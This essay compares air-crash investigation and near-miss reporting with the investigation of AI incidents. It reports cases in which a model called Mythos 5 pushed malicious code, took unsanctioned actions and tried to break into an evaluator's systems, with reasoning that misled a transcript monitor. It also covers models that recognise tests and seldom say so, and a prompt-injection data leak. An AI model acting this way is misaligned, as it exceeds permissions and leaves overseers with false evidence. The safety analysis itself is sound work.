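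Many of today's agents already produce much of this record as they work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which parts of it investigators need. The paper adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error, and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
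|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, technical documentation, a log of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools available, and the information the agent encounters | The user's prompts, web pages and other material the agent read, details of each tool |
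| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The reasoning and actions can also help investigators identify the other two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for visible mistakes, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. To replay an incident, investigators also need access to the exact version of the model, with the same settings.

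Public information is often not enough to trace an AI failure to its cause. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak. But without Copilot's logs and written reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or identified the text as suspect and followed it anyway. Better labelling of outside text might solve the first problem but would do little about the second.

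Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything. Transcripts may contain medical questions, passwords or a company's unpublished plans. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Thirty days is enough for a failure that someone notices at once, but if thieves exploit a flaw in AI-written code two years later, the transcript will probably be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where the stakes are higher, such as when an agent handles money or can use someone's accounts.

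### Can investigators trust the written reasoning?

Much of the evidence about AISI's and Anthropic's incidents comes from the models' own written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt they could have understood their incident without it. But this reasoning may leave out or misstate what drove the behaviour.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the malicious-package incident separately, and they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise evidence of real systems, but something about the situation led it to write the opposite.

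Mythos 5's answers to questions were not reliable either. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged in 13 per cent of cases that they might. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity directly. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool detected signs of the idea that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false results.

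The written reasoning misled another AI. Anthropic uses a model to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour, and when researchers tested that model on this incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When they removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left just the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

If a company finds alarming plans in a model's reasoning and trains them away, it could make later investigations harder. Work cited by Ezell and colleagues found that a model may learn to hide such plans while still acting on them. Replays are a useful check because investigators can see what a model does without relying on its explanation. Air crash investigators also check testimony against other evidence, as when they compared the Eastwind captain's account with the data recorder.

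### Who should investigate?

Macrae contrasts air crash investigators, or "tin kickers", with the agents in the film *Blade Runner*, who secretly hunt down and destroy rogue androids. He thinks institutions act similarly to those agents when they respond to a failure by finding the offending person or machine, punishing or removing it, and keeping the process closed. Air crash investigators instead involve everyone concerned, look at the whole system and keep the final say over their findings.

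The incidents of 2026 support him on this. Withdrawing Mythos 5 would still have left AISI with open internet access, a faulty prompt and no live monitoring. Another company's model also misbehaved in the same test. And if AISI had just closed off its network, nobody would have learned how little Mythos 5 responded to facts about its victim.

But Macrae's investigators are independent, whereas in both cases the inquiry was led by the organisation whose arrangements had contributed to the failure. AISI had designed the test that went wrong. Anthropic had trained the models, chosen which version of Mythos 5 to release and run the misconfigured tests. In aviation, Annex 13's rule on independence is meant to prevent organisations from leading inquiries into their own failures.

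Both organisations deserve credit for publishing findings that embarrassed them. But Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share everything they find. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company has left out. AISI's researchers could replay the model but lacked the training information to test their main theory that training had favoured models that generate justifications for completing tasks.

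Anthropic and AISI have both brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR read transcripts and question staff, who may share confidential information. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a batch that its July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

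METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas an air crash investigator has a legal right to the wreckage and the recorders. A law could give AI investigators similar rights, but it would not guarantee that anyone acts on what they find. According to Macrae, Tesla did not even acknowledge the recommendations federal investigators made after a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

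### The school in Minab

Even when a disaster is obvious, people may be unable to establish what part AI played in it. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military targeting system from the software company Palantir that uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

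Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

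These accounts are less contradictory than they look. If someone gave Maven an old record that listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and still helped send a missile there. Palantir would then be right that its software did not malfunction, and the officials would be right that people relied on it too much. A human could have approved the strike, as Amodei says, but with so many targets in one day, that person may have had little time to check.

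The accounts imply different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs to update it and show the people who approve targets how old it is. If officers ignored warnings, the military needs to change how officers handle them. If the pace of AI-assisted targeting left too little time for checks, commanders would have to slow down even if the software were accurate.

Investigators might be able to learn from Maven's logs what data it used, whether it ranked or recommended the school as a target, and what the officers saw before they approved the strike. If they had the same software and data, they could update the building's record and rerun the recommendation. They could not rerun the officers' decision, so they might still disagree about whether the school would have been hit without AI. For now, the military holds most of the evidence and is investigating itself.

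## Near misses and staged tests

Airlines hardly ever crash any more, yet they go on learning, which obviously weakens the sceptics' argument. In 2016 scheduled US airlines completed a sixth year in a row without a death. Downer, reviewing a book by Macrae for the London School of Economics, points out that a very safe organisation runs short of accidents to study and has to look elsewhere for lessons. Airlines study near misses and ordinary flights. If they can learn from flights that land safely, AI companies may also be able to learn without anything like a crash.

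### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They realised this after landing and told their company, as Jackman recounts in *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (2016). United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

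The FAA started a reporting scheme in May 1975 and within a year had handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. The staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the strip of the form with the name on it, and destroy the original.

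That strip can protect a pilot who broke a rule. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is not competent to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

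According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, some pilots file reports of a few terse lines, apparently just to secure the protection, while others describe a danger in detail even though they broke no rule and gain nothing by reporting it.

In its first three months the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. The FAA and others had replied to 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Many alerts deal with small problems. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes,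 such as the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight.

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports also does not measure how dangerous flying is. It fell from about 108,000 in 2019 to 66,000 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and Tamuz warns that in a voluntary scheme the number can change for reasons unrelated to safety.

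NASA's analysts can notice a rare pattern across the country, but they can't help an airline find its own problems because NASA also removes the airline's name from reports. American Airlines set up a separate scheme with its pilots' union and the FAA. The scheme's members can get procedures or training changed directly, while ASRS can only advise.

### Data from ordinary flights

Reports depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. In one of Downer's examples, a controller who almost confuses two call signs may come close to causing a disaster without knowing it.

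Flight data fill part of this gap. Airlines copy the recorded data after ordinary flights, and software searches them for readings outside set limits, such as too high a speed shortly before landing. Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* traces the voluntary US programmes for this back to ASRS. Airlines also pool their information through ASIAS in the United States, Data4Safety in Europe and IATA's exchange. Analysts can then check whether an event that looks like a fluke at one airline is also happening at others.

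Flight data also cover the flights on which nothing went wrong, so they measure exposure to risk as well as incidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) gives an example with two sectors of airspace, Blue and Red. In Blue, 70 per cent of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, but aircraft there also spend 70 per cent of their flying time doing so, which makes a minute of climbing or descending no more likely to produce an incident than a minute of level flight. In Red, climbs and descents account for 50 per cent of incidents but only 10 per cent of flying time, so a minute of either is nine times as likely to produce an incident as a minute of level flight. Most people in workshops who hear only the incident percentages think that Blue has the bigger problem with climbs and descents.

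This method is limited because the software finds only what somebody told it to look for. Flagging every mistake wouldn't work either, because crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), and almost all of those flights end normally.

### Which events airlines learned from

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Airlines tended to improve more after events with varied causes than after events with similar causes. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes over the previous three years was associated with about 1.7 fewer subsequent events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1.

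An airline executive's story may explain this. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to put back some engine covers, so both engines lost their oil in flight. When the airline considered the two events together, it realised that its insistence on leaving on time had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics. Considered alone, each event looks like individual carelessness.

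The study supports the objection less than it first seems to. Airlines with more accidents have more varied ones, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate, even though the researchers controlled for number. The 12 largest carriers did not seem to benefit from variety in their own events. Their record improved as the whole industry flew more, perhaps because they learned from other airlines or because aircraft and regulations got better. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed accidents and incidents separately, they tested whether varied accidents led to fewer accidents and varied incidents to fewer incidents. They did not test whether incidents alone taught airlines to avoid accidents, which the objection depends on.

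*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen says that people learn from a near miss only if they recognise the category it falls into and know that events in that category have caused accidents before. Otherwise they can mistake it for a success. Pilots landing at Burbank, California, had successfully used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". On 5 March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 used the same approach and went through a 14-foot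 metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

A near miss can be hard to interpret even when instruments record it precisely. For one month, equipment at four US airports tracked how often two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
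|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

No aircraft collided. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's figures reflect danger or skill at moving aircraft around close together. (Georgetown's article puts Atlanta's rate 31 per cent above that of Minneapolis, but by the article's own counts it was about 11 per cent lower.) Memphis is the outlier, with five near collisions when the other airports' combined rate would give about one. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but it too could reflect either danger or skill.

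*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 2003; first published in 1991) discusses how organisations cope when they have so little history. A near miss is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots can avoid them. Organisations can learn more from such an event by treating it as a detailed story rather than a single data point, having people with different expertise interpret it, and thinking through what could easily have happened instead. The "or fewer" in the title covers events that have never happened, which people have to imagine or simulate. Even with these methods, people may disagree about what an event means.

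### Do people need crashes to know what to fear?

A sceptic can reply that near misses are useful only because earlier crashes showed which events were dangerous. Madsen's second condition is nearly the same claim. For example, when Eastwind Flight 517 rolled suddenly but landed safely, the airline might have blamed a faulty yaw damper if two other 737s had not already crashed after similar rolls.

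But Madsen and colleagues measured what airlines did, which may be less than they could have done. Tamuz describes a case in which ASRS analysts saw the danger in time. Skilled pilots had reported almost losing control in the wake of Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts' data did not reach the right people at the FAA, and nobody took corrective action until wake turbulence had caused several accidents. In that case the near misses were informative enough, but the institutions failed to act on them. Still, people in aviation already knew that wakes could bring down aircraft, which must have made the reports easier to understand.

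Some dangers can be recognized before they have caused an accident. In 1989 a Boeing 747 trying to land in fog at Heathrow cleared a hotel by a few feet, and the danger was obvious without statistics on similar accidents. An FAA document describes incident reporting as an accurate early warning system for problems with emerging technologies, and ASRS reports have helped the agency study whether 5G phone signals interfere with the instruments that measure an aircraft's height above the ground. Engineers worried about this interference before it had caused any crash, but they already knew that a false height reading could be dangerous because one had contributed to a fatal crash near Amsterdam in 2009.

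The reply is therefore right about near misses whose danger is hard to see. People can learn from an event without a crash if they understand how it could have killed someone. Otherwise, they tend to carry on until there is a crash. AI has near misses of both kinds. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project, AISI did not have to wait for damage to take it seriously, because human hackers had already shown what such code can do. A chatbot that agrees with its users slightly too often is more like a "slam dunk" landing that works, because the danger is hard to see.

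### Who collects AI near misses?

Nobody collects reports of AI near misses on a scale close to that of ASRS, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Most reporting laws exclude them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor accept them, but both rely largely on news coverage, which rarely includes events that harmed nobody.

The evaluation group METR has begun pooling cases. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, in which AI systems pursued something other than what people intended, in a pilot assessment covering four weeks in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. By comparison, ASRS receives about 400 reports each working day.

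Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins is the closest thing AI has to routine flight-data analysis. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again. This is some evidence that it can catch similar break-ins, but gives little indication of how many unusual ones it would miss. Airlines have the same problem with software that checks flight data against set limits.

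AI companies could easily copy the confidentiality of ASRS, but its immunity would be harder to copy. Pilots report partly because doing so can protect them from an FAA licence suspension. A company whose agent nearly causes harm has often broken no rule that carries a penalty, so immunity would give it little reason to report. Pilots also have a stronger motive than any rule, because their own lives are at risk.

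### Staged tests

AI developers can stage near misses instead of waiting for them. A staged test is a situation built to reveal how an AI system would fail before it fails in real use. A tester might give an agent routine office work, leave a password where it will find it, and see whether the agent uses the password without permission.

Aviation does something similar with flight simulators and fatigue tests, but AI testers can run the same system that customers will use, hundreds of times, in situations that nobody would allow in real life. Such tests are especially valuable for failures people might never notice in ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no confirmed cases. If a model sabotaged this research in a real laboratory, the first sign might be a later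 model with safeguards that didn't work.

A common failure shows up quickly in testing. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs in AISI's July test, which suggests a true rate of between 11 and 35 per cent under those conditions. AISI was also surprised when the model, given a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because the monitor for cheating may miss some cases.

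Good behaviour is much harder to establish. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1 per cent. An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could pass that test and still fail almost 10,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million clean runs on tasks like those in real use.

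### When the model suspects a test

Tests of AI may differ from tests of aircraft in an important way, because software can respond to being tested. Being watched in the test tank could not make the Comet's cabin any stronger. But in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

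In a UK government test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that it acted differently as a result.

Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made. It found such cases in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a model that mentions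 the possibility of a test and then does what it would have done anyway is no problem for the tester.

A model's written reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could correctly identify evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For the model before it, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

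Test results will look too good if a model behaves better because it suspects a test, and too bad if it behaves worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about how far behaving better under suspicion explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The other explanation is that the newer models' training had improved.

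Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Their own replays support this, since mistaken identity did not explain Mythos 5's attacks. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 runs but considers in 960 of them that it may be in a test. Someone who counted only the other 40 could not rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent. This count is pessimistic, because the 960 runs surely provide some evidence, but nobody can say how much until someone measures the effect of suspicion.

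### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These doubts matter because companies use staged tests to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Anthropic claims that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from much of what remained. The second claim relies partly on tests of the models' behaviour. The report lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

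In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

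If a model can tell when it is being tested, a dangerous model might produce the same clean results as a safe one. Monitoring in real use could then reveal the difference. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers a different section, on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models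 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If the models were safe in July mainly because of what they could not do, Anthropic and METR will have to repeat the assessment for each more capable successor.

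## When a lesson carries over to the next design

Aviation regulators don't have to start again with every new airliner, because each one closely resembles older ones that have flown for years. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this resemblance matters as much as the investigations. An industry can notice its failures and explain them thoroughly but still learn little of use if its next product is very different from the last.

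### One failure in a billion hours

US regulators want each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of a billion hours before it fails. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check this by running the system and waiting.

The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs also applies to hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would therefore need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, the test would still take about 342 years.

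Engineers try to get around this with redundancy, which means fitting more units than the aircraft needs. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a single unit in tests and use it to calculate the chance that both fail.

Two units rarely fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. If just 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both units, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. To know whether 1 per cent is the right figure, engineers would have to know about causes that may never have occurred. Downer (2009), in *When Failure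 is an Option*, concludes that redundancy calculations give regulators imperfect predictions.

Tests also differ from real flights in ways that are hard to judge. To check that an engine can survive birds, testers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon (thawed ones have lost moisture). Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. These details wouldn't matter much for most machines, but jet engines must be far more reliable. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer.

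### How airliners get past the limit

Jet airliners have nevertheless been about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer explains this by saying that regulators in practice rely on how earlier aircraft performed rather than on the calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. This approach requires long service, thorough investigation of failures, and design stability, meaning that the industry changes its aircraft very little from one version to the next.

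Design stability is essential because no new type of aircraft could fly enough hours to come close to proving its reliability from its own record. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and have flown 1,969 million since 1959. At the 2025 rate, the whole fleet takes almost 13 years to fly a billion hours. Even if a particular kind of failure had never happened in the history of jet travel, the 3/*n* rule would only put its rate below about 1.5 per billion hours. The evidence for a new type's reliability therefore has to come from older types, and their record applies only if the new type is like them.

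Manufacturers give up fuel savings to keep new airliners similar to earlier ones. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both save weight, and therefore fuel, but Downer points out that military aircraft had used them for decades before airliners adopted them on a large scale.

Boeing, for example, refined the 737 over decades. The table gives the company's figures for accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone.

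| Boeing 737 version | Fatal losses to 2025 | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 (Next Generation) | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The rate fell by about two-thirds with each of the first two changes of generation. Better aircraft explain only part of this, because pilot training, air traffic control and warning systems were also improving. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) classifies aircraft losses from 1994 to 2003. Investigators named the flight crew as the main cause in 62 per cent of the losses with a known cause, and the aircraft in 14 per cent.

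Composite aircraft are harder for Downer to explain. *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*, an engineering textbook, says that aluminium aircraft became safe through trial and error, and that very little of this knowledge carries over to composites. Yet the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, which have largely composite wings and fuselages, have good safety records. Boeing's table lists no lost 787s, although it leaves out the Air India crash because the cause is undetermined. It lists one lost A350, which hit a coastguard aircraft on a runway in Tokyo in 2024, and everyone aboard the A350 escaped. Either the military's experience with composites was a good substitute for the airlines' own, as Downer would say, or careful engineers can change more at once than he thinks.

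### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that broke with earlier designs. It cruised at about twice the speed of sound, so it needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys, and a nose that tilted down to let the pilots see the runway. Only 14 entered service. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde caught fire as it took off from Paris and crashed, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground.

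Before its crash in 2000, Concorde had flown passengers for 24 years without a death. The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000) points out that the fleet had made fewer than 80,000 flights in that time, and that 737s made more than that every ten days. By the 3/*n* rule, 80,000 safe flights show only that the fatal accident rate is below about 38 per million, an upper limit more than 40 times the rate of the earliest 737s. Phillips (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* that a single crash turned Concorde, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous.

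Downer says Concorde made about 50,000 flights in its lifetime and the 737 made about 232 million over the same period. Both figures look wrong. Boeing's 2004 summary gives Concorde a rate of 11.36 losses per million flights, which implies about 88,000 flights, since one Concorde was lost. The same summary implies roughly 100 million flights for the first two generations of 737 up to 2003. The Next Generation models had added more by then, but 232 million would be over half of the 430 million flights made by all the Western-built jets in the summary. Downer's 737 figure may be a total for a later date.

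His conclusion still holds after the correction. Concorde's one fatal crash in 88,000 flights is about 13 times the rate of the earliest 737s. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, but a plane as safe as those 737s would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of a fatal crash in that many flights, and a plane as safe as the next generation about 2 per cent.

The way the aircraft caught fire also supports him. *Concorde Findings* (2022), from France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reports that a metal strip that had fallen off another airliner cut one of Concorde's tyres. A 4.5-kilogram piece of the tyre then hit the underside of the wing. The blow pushed the fuel in the full tank sideways, and the moving fuel burst the tank outwards away from the point of impact, making the large hole through which most of the fuel escaped.

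Engineers could not reproduce this rupture even when they knew what they were looking for. BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* (2022) describes tests in which they fired pieces of tyre at tanks of liquid. Their equipment could launch a 4.8-kilogram piece at 106 metres per second, but the investigators estimated that the real piece had hit at about 140, so the test piece had only about 60 per cent of the energy. The tests did confirm that a blow in one place could push the tank outwards in another, but the rest of the analysis had to rely on computer models.

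But novelty only partly explains the crash. In 1979 tyres burst on a Concorde leaving Washington, and debris punctured its fuel tanks, though the plane landed safely. The leak in Paris was about ten times larger, but the earlier event had already shown that a burst tyre could puncture a tank. BEA's *Concorde Recommendations* (2022) recommended that regulators, manufacturers and airlines analyse such events on Concorde better and correct problems faster.

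A small fleet makes it harder to learn from experience. Air France had six Concordes and about thirty people in the division that flew them, compared with more than a hundred Airbuses and over a thousand flight crew. With so few flights, dangerous combinations of events rarely occur, and fewer people are there to notice them.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have both of Concorde's disadvantages. About 400 were operating worldwide in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the reliability that the US regulator requires.

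Nuclear reactors also vary much more than airliners. Some use pressurised water, some boiling water and some gas, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries repeatedly explained that their own reactors were different. They were often right, but as Downer points out, if an accident at one plant isn't relevant to another, then neither are the first plant's years without an accident.

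Serious reactor meltdowns have been much more frequent than officially predicted. Downer cites one estimate of a serious meltdown for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, which would mean one every seven or eight years with 400 reactors.

Downer grants that some lessons carry over. After Fukushima, where floodwater disabled the backup generators, designers are unlikely to put all of a plant's generators underground. He distinguishes these broad lessons from the very specific ones aviation collects, such as how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets in salty air.

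The variety among reactor designs is partly a choice, so the contrast with airliners is not fixed. France built most of its reactors to a few standard designs. When inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one in 2021, the operator knew which others to check, and it found similar cracks in several of them. Standard designs let operators apply a lesson to more reactors, but they also repeat any flaw across them, and the French operator had to shut down a number of reactors at once.

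### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). But it had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

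MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explains that the software did exactly what its faulty specification required. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so most pilots had never heard of it.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. This time an explanation came within nine days rather than years. The FAA ordered airlines to warn pilots that a faulty sensor could force the nose down and to tell them how to respond, but the order did not mention MCAS.

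On 3 December, FAA analysts estimated that the design, if not fixed, would cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. That is more than the previous generation of 737s has had from all causes. The estimate assumed that 1 per cent of crews would fail to follow the order successfully. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

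Boeing and the FAA both defended the decision to wait. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the timetable for the new software was consistent with the FAA's analysis and usual process. People could have believed this was reasonable because the estimated risk over a few months was low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019, so the estimate implied only a little over a 1 per cent chance of another crash in the period between the two crashes.

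The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that 99 per cent of crews would cope, and there was little evidence for that assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had failed, although neither had received the FAA's instructions. The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA issued those instructions. They followed them by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, but could not turn the control wheel by hand at such high speed, and they later switched the motor back on.

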